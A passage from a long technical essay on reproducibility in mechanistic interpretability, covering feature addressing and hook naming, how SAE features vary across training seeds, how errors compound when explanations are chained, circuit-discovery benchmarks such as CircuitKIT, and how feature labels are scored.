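The approach worked best on a narrow subject, the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most connections among the features active on these sums were interpretable. For example, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This is a general result about the transcoder, but it may not fully explain how the model adds. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. The August 2025 report warns that transcoders can split such shapes into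 separate lookup features.

Other attempts start from existing graphs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a project that began with the Dallas graph. The method is to run related prompts in varied contexts and compare when each of the graph's features becomes active, which could show whether the label on a "Texas" feature still fits elsewhere. Michael Kenney's circuit-motifs, which Lin and colleagues present, uses a technique from systems biology to look for small wiring patterns that recur in attribution graphs. Two graphs can share a pattern without sharing a mechanism, so matching patterns doesn't merge the graphs' findings. Hanna and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that it was still unknown how to combine several circuits into one account of a task.

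A finding can also generalise across methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies using the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, and reports analogous results. This makes it less likely that the original finding was an artefact of the transcoder, but it doesn't extend the finding to new prompts.

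## Does an identifier keep pointing to the same thing?

An attribution graph refers to most of its contents by name. The node `20_15589_9` in the Dallas graph is useful only to a reader who can find feature 15589 in the same dictionary, at the same place in the same model. If the file names the set of dictionaries, such as `gemmascope-transcoder-16k`, a reader can trace a graph on Neuronpedia back to its features as long as those names still work. Even then, a finding about feature 15589 may not apply to another dictionary, because retraining can produce different features.

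### Places in a model

TransformerLens 3 renamed many hook points. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the new names with the old ones as aliases, for example:

| Place in block 5 | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the block | `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.5.hook_in` |
| Residual stream leaving the block | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |
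| Output of the MLP | `blocks.5.hook_mlp_out` | `blocks.5.mlp.hook_out` |

Larson expects the aliases to last throughout version 3, but version 4.0 may drop them because they take work to maintain. The project has followed semantic versioning since Meyer announced the policy in *TransformerLens 2.0*, so changes that break existing code have to wait for a new major version. If a paper gives a hook name and a major version, readers should therefore be able to find the place again.

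Other tools use their own names for the parts of a model. nnsight uses whatever the model's original code uses, such as `model.transformer.h[5]` for GPT-2. Those names vary from model to model, so Dumas built nnterp, which uses `layers[5]`. interp-engine has 34 standard points that cover every architecture it supports, including models with several parallel residual streams. Lin argues that standard points let researchers compare equivalent parts of different models. That is true for people who use the same tool, but each new standard also adds another set of names to translate.

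Translating between two names is easy if both refer to the same numbers. A more serious problem is a name that still works but returns something else. For instance, TransformerLens' list gives `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` as the new name for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`. `hook_attn_out` meant what attention adds to the residual stream, and `hook_resid_mid` meant the stream after that addition. If the stream enters the block as (3, 1) and attention adds (0.5, −1), `hook_attn_out` is (0.5, −1) and `hook_resid_mid` is (3.5, 0). One of the entries is probably a documentation mistake, but anyone who relied on it would get numbers in the expected format and no error message.

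Some aliases aren't exact synonyms. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* covers AltUp, a design in which layers pass on a stack of residual streams. In this design, `hook_in` gives the whole stack, but `hook_resid_pre` only the active stream. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, old names such as `hook_attn_in` normally give the residual stream before normalisation, but in OLMo 2 and BERT-style models they give the stream after attention.

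Compatibility mode also changes the values at a hook point. It can only be undone by reloading the model, and calling it twice repeats the centring. The documentation is inconsistent about whether the old names work without it. According to the TransformerLens migration guide they do, but according to the compatibility page they are registered only after the call.

Token positions can also shift. By default, TransformerLens puts a start-of-text token in front of the prompt, even for models trained without one. A token at position 9 would be at position 8 without this addition. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, this setting causes most off-by-one errors in positions.

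### One feature address, part by part

Take Neuronpedia's three-part address for a feature in one of Joseph Bloom's dictionaries, `gpt2-small@0-res-jb:145`.

The first part, `gpt2-small`, is Neuronpedia's name for the model. Hugging Face calls it `openai-community/gpt2`, and TransformerLens used to call it `gpt2` but now shows a warning when someone uses that name. More importantly, a model's name doesn't specify one set of weights. This hardly matters for GPT-2, whose weights are years old, but EleutherAI published its Pythia models at many stages of training, and a feature direction from one stage may be of little use at another. TransformerLens can load a particular stage or commit (a saved state of the files), but Neuronpedia's ID has no separate field for either.

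The second part, `0-res-jb`, is short for a file, which Neuronpedia's page locates at `jbloom/GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted/blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`. The 0 therefore means the residual stream entering block 0. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* shows that the 12 in its name means the stream leaving block 12, so the same layer number in the two naming schemes refers to places one block apart. The Gemma page gives the full hook name, in the old style. Its settings don't include a training seed or a model version, and the only random seeds on the page belong to evaluations run afterwards.

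One dictionary can have several names. Neuronpedia records that the file behind its `3-gemmascope-res-16k` is in a folder called `average_l0_59`, named for the number of features active at a time, about 59. The short name omits that number. SAELens uses a third style, as in `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`, the example in its documentation. The file history of Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* shows that Google deleted some of its folders called `canonical`. Code that pointed straight at a deleted folder would fail. SAELens still uses the name, presumably by translating it into one of the remaining folders.

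Old hook names are also still used in dictionary names. In the releases described in *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, the dictionary for layer 5 is named `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`. If TransformerLens drops that alias, users will still be able to load the dictionary with that string, but they won't be able to use it to locate the dictionary's place in the model.

The last part, 145, is a position in the file. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the order of features is arbitrary. If somebody shuffles the encoder and decoder in the same way, the dictionary still computes the same thing, but number 145 is a different feature. Anyone who converts a dictionary to a new format therefore has to preserve the order.

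Recording the exact commits of the model and the dictionary, along with the hook point, weight processing and index, solves all of these problems. Feature 145 then refers to exactly one encoder vector and one decoder vector. It still has no label or known activations, so people can identify a feature exactly without knowing what it represents.

The software around the dictionaries changes too. Since version 6, loading a dictionary in SAELens returns only the SAE instead of three items. Code that expects three should still work, with a warning, according to the SAELens migration guide. Changes to the training defaults are easier to miss. Version 6 raised the starting threshold for JumpReLU features from 0.001 to 0.01, so someone who relies on the defaults may get a different dictionary than in earlier versions. Weight centring also affects the result, and SAELens' *Training SAEs* advises that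 it's often best to turn it off.

### Same model, same data, different features

Suppose a researcher does keep everything the same, including the order of the training data, and changes only the random seed that sets the dictionary's initial weights. To find out whether the same features come back, she needs a way to match the two dictionaries that ignores their numbering. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

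$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Here are invented similarities for two dictionaries with three features each:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| $a_2$ | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| $a_3$ | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ are closest to $b_1$. A one-to-one assignment matches each feature with a different partner so that the total is as high as possible. Here it pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_2$ with $b_2$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$, for a total of 2.05. If $a_2$ were paired with $b_1$ instead, the total would be at most 1.45. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing for thousands of features without trying every possibility.

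With a threshold of 0.7, two of the three features are shared and $a_3$ is what Paulo and Belrose call an orphan. Their own test is stricter. They match the encoder and decoder vectors separately, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features, trained on the same MLP in Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. In a catalogue of the first Llama dictionary, 70% of the entries would therefore have no close counterpart in the second.

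Training more dictionaries didn't solve the problem. Paulo and Belrose trained nine on the Pythia model, and about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap rose with longer training but fell with larger dictionaries, which is worrying because recent releases have mostly grown. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local optima, so where training starts affects which one it reaches.

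Some orphans are interpretable. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", with a score of 0.865 for how well the label predicted its activations. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. Someone could have written a sensible account of the first feature, but a colleague using the other dictionary could not have looked it up.

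Changing the dictionary's size causes a related problem. In feature splitting, several narrower features in a large dictionary replace one general feature in a small one. A specific feature can also absorb some of the cases a general one would otherwise cover. For example, a dictionary may have a feature for words that start with L and another for *lion*, and the first may not activate on *lion* because the second already does. The general feature then has an exception that its label doesn't mention. One-to-one matching works poorly with splitting because it can pair a general feature with only one of its narrower replacements.

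### Can better training bring the same features back?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency between training runs as an essential test of a dictionary. One of their reasons is practical. If features came back reliably, people could carry labels over from one dictionary to the next instead of producing them again. They measure consistency with

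$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, A') = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i \cdot a'_j|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_j\|}$$

where $n$ is the number of features in each dictionary and $M$ is a one-to-one pairing. In other words, it is the average similarity under the best pairing. For the small matrix above it would be 2.05/3, or 0.68. Song and colleagues report about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries trained on a language model's activations, and conclude that the pessimism about SAEs is premature.

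That number is consistent with the 30% because it is an average similarity, not a share of features. Three pairs with a similarity of 0.68 each would have the same average as the pairs in the matrix, but none would pass the 0.7 threshold.

They also have a theoretical argument. Suppose a dictionary never produces the same sum from two different combinations of up to $k$ features. If two such dictionaries both reconstruct a rich enough set of examples perfectly, with at most $k$ features active each time, they must contain the same features, apart from order and scale. The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of

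$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

examples, where $d$ is the number of features. With 16 features and 3 active at a time, that is 940,800. In an artificial test of this size, 50,000 examples were enough for TopK dictionaries to recover the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. But the researchers knew the right dictionary size and sparsity in advance. Nobody knows either for a language model, and real dictionaries don't reconstruct activations perfectly.

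Two other groups found the opposite ranking on language models. Paulo and Belrose's ReLU dictionaries, trained with an older sparsity penalty, were more stable than their TopK ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, agree. Their main experiment trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each and only the seed changed. For each feature $i$ in one dictionary, they calculated how often something similar appeared in the $N = 95$ others:

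$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{k : \max_j \cos(e_i, e_j^{(k)}) \ge 0.7\}$$

Here $e_i$ is the feature's decoder direction and $e_j^{(k)}$ is that of feature $j$ in dictionary $k$. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The next table compares several designs. Explained variance measures how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, where 1 is perfect.

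| Design | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with the older penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The most stable design reconstructs activations worst. JumpReLU, which Google DeepMind uses, is a reasonable compromise in this comparison. Longer training made the TopK dictionaries more stable up to a point, but about 8% of their features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

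Unstable features also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and still saw a much smaller effect on reconstruction and the model's predictions. Labels for unstable features were more likely to describe surface details, with the word "substring" appearing in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of labels for stable features.

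The more surprising result concerns where the unstable features point. Individually they don't come back, but together they occupy much the same part of activation space in every run. A small example shows how this can happen. Let one dictionary contain the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let another contain

$$\left(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23\right),\quad \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right)$$

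No feature in the first set has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the second, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which they crowded into a two-dimensional plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every dictionary, while the 20 in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding can cause instability, but they acknowledge that it doesn't prove crowding explains every unstable feature in a real model.

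This suggests that unstable features reflect something real in the model, and that a name for the whole subspace might still apply after retraining. But a claim about one direction within it would still be tied to one dictionary. The reappearance rate may be more useful to someone who wants to cite a feature. If a feature's page showed that it had reappeared in 95 of 95 retrained dictionaries, readers would have good reason to expect it in the next one. Cost is an obstacle, since most dictionaries are expensive to train even once.

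Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new dictionary from them. It had fewer unstable features than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed activations nearly as well.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tests a simpler change, penalizing large weights during training. On Pythia-70M, with TopK dictionaries and three seeds, the share of live features that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering, which adds a feature's direction to the model's activations as it generates text, also worked better. The text changed as expected from the feature's label in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%, counting only features with a valid label.

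The penalty also killed about 90% of the features. With 40 features active at a time, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived. If 35% of those were shared, that is about 600 features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly works by choosing a smaller dictionary, but they didn't train a small dictionary without it to compare. Without the penalty, under 2% of features were shared, far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on a larger Pythia model, so comparing percentages across experiments requires some caution.

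### Across dictionaries, versions and models

Mathlib's names are no more permanent than hook names, but each one refers to a formal statement or definition that fixes its meaning. If two people define a concept differently, they can prove that their definitions agree, as mathlib does for its two notions of a prime number. Nobody can prove that $a_2$ and $b_2$ are the same feature. Their similarity is 0.75, and whether they count as the same depends on a threshold somebody chose.

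Mathlib has a table that matches Lean 3 names to their Lean 4 replacements. The table can flag a match as only approximate and likely to cause errors later, or mark an old name as having no counterpart. Researchers could publish a similar table whenever they replace a dictionary, with a similarity score for each pair of features. In the invented example, $a_3$ would be listed as having no counterpart. However, researchers couldn't tell from a similarity of 0.75 which inputs the two features treat differently, whereas a mathematician can see how two statements differ by reading them.

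Two vectors in a fixed file define a feature as exactly as a formal statement defines a theorem. But people usually cite a feature for what it is about, such as Texas, and the vectors don't establish that. Later proofs, by contrast, use a theorem's formal statement itself.

An index may keep some of its meaning between versions of a model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes dictionaries for the base models and a fine-tuned version of each for the corresponding chat model. Fine-tuning starts from the base dictionary, so feature 500 in the chat version began as feature 500 in the base version. Its direction may have changed, but a researcher can compare the two without searching for a match.

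A shared random seed can also make dictionaries look more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope began from the same seed. Another group had matched features between adjacent layers in Gemma Scope, and Paulo and Belrose think that result probably depended on the shared seed.

Researchers usually can't use cosine similarity to compare features from different models, because the activations may have different lengths, and even when the lengths are equal the axes have no common meaning. They have to compare what the features do instead. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work that identifies corresponding features in different architectures, and a benchmark that checks matches between seeds by removing a feature or substituting its partner. The Dallas graphs are an informal example of the same approach. In both Claude 3.5 Haiku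 and Gemma 2 2B, changing the "Texas" features changed the capital in the answer. These interventions give a reason to treat the features as counterparts, which a reader could not have learned from the features' addresses.

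## Can one finding be built on another?

Suppose a researcher can look up every feature in the Dallas graph, which shows that Gemma 2 2B gets from Dallas to Austin partly by way of Texas. She wants to use this finding as one step in a larger account of how the model recalls geography. She needs to know what the finding depends on, in case some of that has changed or turns out to be wrong. She also needs to know how much error the finding would add to her account.

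### What one claim depends on

The main evidence is Hanna and colleagues' swap of Texas features for California ones, which changed the answer to *Sacramento*.

| Dependency | In this case | Where a reader can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Gemma 2 2B | The graph file has the model's name but needn't identify the exact version |
| Hook point | The normalised input to each MLP | The dictionary's pages on Neuronpedia |
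| Dictionary | Gemma Scope transcoders | An optional field in the graph file |
| Dictionary's training data | Google's own text collection | Not public, and a feature page names the Pile instead |
| Labels | "Texas", for a group of six features | In the graph file, without the reasons for choosing it. For single features, Neuronpedia names the labelling model and method |
| Test prompts | The Dallas prompt, and another that supplied the California features | The graph file has only the first |
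| Intervention and result | Texas features multiplied by −4, California features by 10 | The paper's text, since the graph file has no field for either |

The tools therefore leave out the experiment that supports the claim. nnsight's original intervention graph could have stored it, but the library no longer works that way. Some details are missing from the tools altogether, such as the random seed used to train the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

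Whether a finding holds can depend heavily on the exact version of the weights. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that the attention heads that perform a task may change as a model trains for longer, while the overall algorithm stays the same. A finding that names particular heads can therefore go out of date even if its description of the algorithm still holds.

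Anyone who relies on a feature's label also relies on the choices made in producing it. Lin and colleagues describe adding an OpenAI model trained only on Python code to Neuronpedia. Existing labelling methods gave unhelpful labels like "snippets of code", so the team wrote a method for Python, which gave more specific ones like "for loop and its iterable". They also removed or replaced words in the sample code that weren't in the model's training data.

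Assumptions are the hardest to trace, because authors often don't write them down. In May 2026 Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu examined 10 interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They picked the papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the omission is across the field.

### Why explanations don't chain like theorems

A theorem adds no error to the proofs that use it. The longest chain of references in mathlib has 84 links, and the kernel checked the last declaration as strictly as the first. If each link independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all 84 held would be about 1 in 7,000.

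Explanations of models are approximate, so their errors can accumulate. Suppose someone explains a behaviour in five steps, and each explanation correctly predicts its own step on 90% of prompts. Suppose also that the explanations fail independently, meaning that a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. Then all five are right on

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59% of prompts. To be right on 90% of prompts overall, each step would need to be right on about 98%.

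The independence assumption could easily be wrong:

| Where the explanations fail | All five are right on |
|---|---|
| All on the same prompts | 90% of prompts |
| Independently | 59% |
| Never on the same prompt | 50% |

An unusual prompt might make every step fail at once, which would push the figure towards 90%. If one explanation fails on foreign place names and another on long prompts, the failures overlap less and the figure moves towards 50%.

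It can also fall below 50%, because a researcher who tests one step usually gives it the model's own activations. In a chain, the second explanation works from the output of the first, which may already be slightly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues have this problem with their replacement model, because they trained its transcoders only on the original model's activations, but the later transcoders receive activations that earlier ones have altered. But the final prediction may also be right more often than the steps are, since a later step might not use the detail that an earlier one got wrong.

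Published faithfulness scores can't simply be multiplied like this. Most of them measure how much of an effect a circuit recovers, not the share of prompts it gets right, and some can be negative.

Causal models predict what happens when someone intervenes on a system. When such a model is simplified in steps, the total error can exceed the sum of the errors at each step. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) simplify a model of how two air conditioners affect a room's temperature, first by ignoring one unit and then by ignoring the other as well. They measure each error with the KL divergence, which is 0 if two models predict the same probabilities and grows as the predictions differ. With both units on their highest setting, the first simplification has an error of 0.22 and the second an error of 0.39. These add up to 0.61, but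 the error of the final model relative to the original is 1.52. The original predicts a temperature above the minimum in 39% of cases, and the final model in almost none.

The second simplification looked acceptable because they compared it with the first simplified model, which already understated high temperatures. Rischel and Weichwald prove that with this measure the total can be as large as you like even when both steps have tiny errors. They propose another measure, for which

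$$e(M \to M'') \le e(M \to M') + e(M' \to M'')$$

where $M$ is the original model, $M'$ the first simplification and $M''$ the second. In the same example the two errors are 0.20 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of explanation error with a similar guarantee, provided that the successive explanations are compatible. Five steps with an error of 0.1 each would then have a total error of at most 0.5. That limit is useful, but it still allows a large total error even when the error in each step is small.

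Two causal links can each be correct and still give a wrong prediction when combined. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) proves this with three variables, where the first affects the third both directly and through the second. The three-node Dallas graph has the same shape. Suppose an explanation includes the links from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to *Austin*, with exactly the right weights, but omits the direct link from Dallas to *Austin*. It predicts that switching Dallas off lowers the score for *Austin* by 6, but the score falls by 8. Checking the two links separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because both are correct.

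The safest response is to test the whole chain. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, replaces all 32 of the model's MLPs at once and compares the finished images on 512 prompts. It does this because a small error in each block could grow into a large change in the image.

A circuit can also depend on parts that nobody has explained. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses circuits with such parts, called error nodes, which attribution graphs also contain. The circuits that people interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A later researcher therefore can't reuse the interpreted part alone, because it doesn't work without the uninterpreted part.

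The researcher with the Dallas graph would therefore have to run a new experiment on the model to test her larger account, though the earlier work saves her the effort of finding the Texas step.

### A shared format for circuits

CircuitKIT, a framework Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, saves every circuit as a record called `CircuitScores`. The record contains the task, the model's name, the method and settings used to find the circuit, and a score for each attention head, MLP or neuron. Thirteen discovery methods produce this record. A researcher can run six kinds of test on a saved circuit and later use the same file to decide which parts of the model to remove or retrain.

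Two of the tests score a circuit as the Colosseum experiment scored a patch, by the fraction of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that it closes. The patching test replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt. The ablation test, as Seth and colleagues ran it, sets everything outside the circuit to zero. They tried six of the discovery methods on GPT-2 small's well-studied task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", and compared the top 15 parts from each method with the 15 attention heads in the published circuit:

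| Method | How it looks for a circuit | Patching | Ablation | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates effects from gradients | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | Averages gradients between two prompts | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | Chooses a different path between the prompts | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| ACDC | Removes connections one by one | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |
| IBCircuit | Trains a mask over the model's parts | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
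| CD-T | Splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

ACDC scored low partly because the comparison forced its result to a fixed size. CD-T does well on both tests without finding any of the published heads, and 12 of its top 15 parts are MLPs. Two people could therefore build on "the circuit" for this task but use different parts of the model, so citations need to include the discovery method as well as the behaviour.

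The two tests can also lead to opposite conclusions. Seth and colleagues looked for a circuit behind refusals of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The circuit scored 0.85 on patching but −2.61 on ablation. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, the model leaned towards complying. An engineer who saw only the patching score might have kept this circuit in a smaller model and expected the refusals to survive.

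Seth and colleagues also used circuits to change models. On Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, they removed the 30% of units that each method ranked lowest and measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions. The model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy with IBCircuit's ranking, 57.1% with EAP-IG's, and 51.9% when they removed units at random. Across ten ranking methods, those with higher patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). In another experiment, they retrained only the parameters a circuit marked as important. Over 16 combinations of model and ranking method, this was on average no better than retraining a random selection of the same size.

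The pruning correlation comes from one model, one task and one random seed, so it may not hold in general. Still, it shows that a circuit that scores well on one test may not be useful for something else. A mathlib theorem, by contrast, can be used in any proof where its hypotheses hold.

CircuitKIT makes it much easier to pass a result from one tool to another. However, its record doesn't link a circuit to the earlier findings it relies on, and doesn't yet cover sparse autoencoder features. The licence allows free use for research but forbids commercial use without a separate agreement.

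### Maps and replications

A researcher who wants to know whether anyone has repeated an experiment can look at Neuronpedia's *Interpretability Explorer*, a crowdsourced map that opened in April 2026 and was still in beta that December. Contributors add papers, notebooks, datasets and videos under each topic, and each item has its own link. A replication can appear near the original paper, but the map doesn't record which later findings depend on that paper.

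Some of the replications will come from MechInterp-Replication, a project by Zach Goldfine that Lin and colleagues describe. It gives AI coding agents a standard procedure for repeating a paper's experiments on other models and submitting the results to a public repository. Goldfine's first draft repeated Anthropic's work on emotion concepts in six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's team hopes that later versions will also produce code, so that others can quickly rerun a replication.

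*Mechanist* (2026) describes another AI system that does similar work, which its developers tested on 16 recent papers covering nine topics. It scored 92.2% for how reliably it carried out experiments and 86.5% for how it analysed the results, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. These scores measure the quality of the replications, not the share of original findings that held up.

*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents a system that reruns a study's code and data instead of judging only the written paper. The system's judgments matched those of human judges over 80% of the time, and it found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. This is encouraging because a paper can read well even when its code doesn't support the conclusion.

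A replication that only reaches the published answer is harder to interpret. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an AI agent's apparent agreement with human explanations can hide problems. For example, the human explanation may be wrong, or the AI may have read the original paper during training.

Human teams have produced mixed results too. When Goodfire tested circuit tracing on a known mechanism in GPT-2, it found relevant features, but its description of the mechanism differed from the earlier one. Only researchers who had relied on the details of the earlier description, rather than on the general finding, would need to recheck their work.

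At present, people who rely on a finding might never hear that a later test weakened it. Lan and colleagues give the example of a researcher who retested the "Mary" and "John" circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The researcher reported this in a comment on the forum LessWrong, so people who read the original paper but not the comment wouldn't know about the weaker result.

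### A graph of claims

Lan and colleagues want a public platform where comments like this are kept permanently and each claim is linked to its support. A user could open a claim to see the plots, assumptions and other claims it depends on, then trace the support for each of those until she reached assumptions that everyone in the discussion accepted. Users could also mark a link as weak or strong.

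A hypothetical audit shows why this might help. A hospital wants to rely on a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The auditors rerun the main experiments with the same model version, tokenizer, random seeds, hardware, code and test set, and get similar results. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they use a logit difference instead, several components that had seemed important have almost no effect, or a negative one, so the study's conclusion was wrong even though its measurements were repeatable.

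A claim graph would link the study's conclusion to the assumption that probability is a suitable measure. Once the auditors rejected that assumption, alerts would go out about the conclusion and everything built on it.

The links would be matters of opinion, though. Lean extracts mathlib's dependencies from the proofs, but people would have to add the links between claims, perhaps with help from AI agents. Lan and colleagues accept that no such graph would be complete and that researchers may disagree about what a claim depends on. They would let people keep separate versions of the graph and copy each other's versions.

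Lan and colleagues also propose using probabilistic logic to estimate how likely each claim is to be true and to update the estimates when new evidence arrives, though they would treat the estimates only as suggestions. As in the five-step example, the difficulty is that the estimates depend on how failures of different claims are related, which is usually unknown.

People can already use CircuitKIT, the explorer and Goldfine's replication project, but the claim graph, the alerts and the platform are still proposals. Lan and colleagues say they haven't yet gathered the active users the platform would need, and they plan to begin with surveys and workshops. Persuading people to take part could be difficult, since checking a small part of someone else's paper does little for a career. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions would help.

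### Is it too early for standards?

Some researchers may feel that formal standards would restrict a young field or force unsuitable rules on unusual experiments. Lan and colleagues reply that the rules should cover only the minimum, that each should have a stated justification, and that the community should remove any that prove arbitrary. They think waiting is also risky, because the literature may become too large and varied to organise later.

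Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology called MIAME, a 2001 standard for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. It lists the minimum that researchers must report so that others can interpret, repeat and compare their results. Lan and colleagues don't give evidence of how well it worked, but it is a helpful model because people can write a reporting standard without deciding which method is best. Requiring everyone to use the patching test would have hidden the problem with the refusal circuit. A rule that people must name their test and publish its settings would not have hidden it, and would fill several gaps in the table for the Dallas claim.

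Another objection is that standards are unnecessary if a method works in practice, for example if it steers a model successfully. Lan and colleagues answer that people still have to agree on what counts as successful steering and check that the benchmark resembles the situations where they will use the model.

They also consider the objection that techniques change too quickly for standards to last. They argue that general approaches such as activation patching and steering have endured, much as good programming habits have outlasted particular software tools. This argument is more convincing for experiments than for the things researchers catalogue. A 2022 rule about how to report a patching experiment would still be useful, but Neuronpedia has changed the main unit it catalogues several times since then.

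## Are feature labels and circuits tested before others rely on them?

Requiring people to name their test helps readers only if the test measures something worth knowing. Interpretability researchers have tests for labels, dictionaries and circuits, and several groups have recently checked those tests.

### Scoring a label

Researchers usually test a feature label by giving it to a language model, called the scorer, and asking it to predict when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of this test. In simulation, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, the scorer predicts the feature's strength at each token, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Detection takes less compute because the scorer only picks out the passages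 that activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

Here is an invented detection test for the label "words that start with S":

| Passage | Scorer's prediction | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| "the sun came out" | Active | Active |
| "a bag of sand" | Active | Active |
| "a short walk" | Active | Silent |
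| "the river froze" | Silent | Silent |
| "an old table" | Silent | Silent |
| "green tea" | Silent | Silent |

The scorer is right on five passages out of six, or 83%, which would be typical. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reports an average label score of 0.84 for one of the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

A score like this can make a label look better than it is, because the test usually includes many passages that activate the feature, while ordinary text may contain very few. Suppose a scorer correctly classifies 90% of the passages that activate the feature and 90% of those that don't, and that one passage in 100 activates it. Out of 10,000 passages, the scorer would pick 90 of the 100 that activate the feature, but also 990 that don't. Only about 8% of the passages it picked would activate the feature.

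The score also doesn't show whether the feature affects the model's output, because the scorer's only task is to predict when the feature is active. Some features are easier to label than others, and Gerasimov and colleagues found higher scores for features that reappear when the dictionary is retrained.

### Absorption

The silent feature in "a short walk" comes from a real case in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024). Feature 6510 in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a feature's activations that are correct with the share of real cases it catches, and 1 is perfect.) But the feature does not activate on the token "short", even though the model can spell that word.

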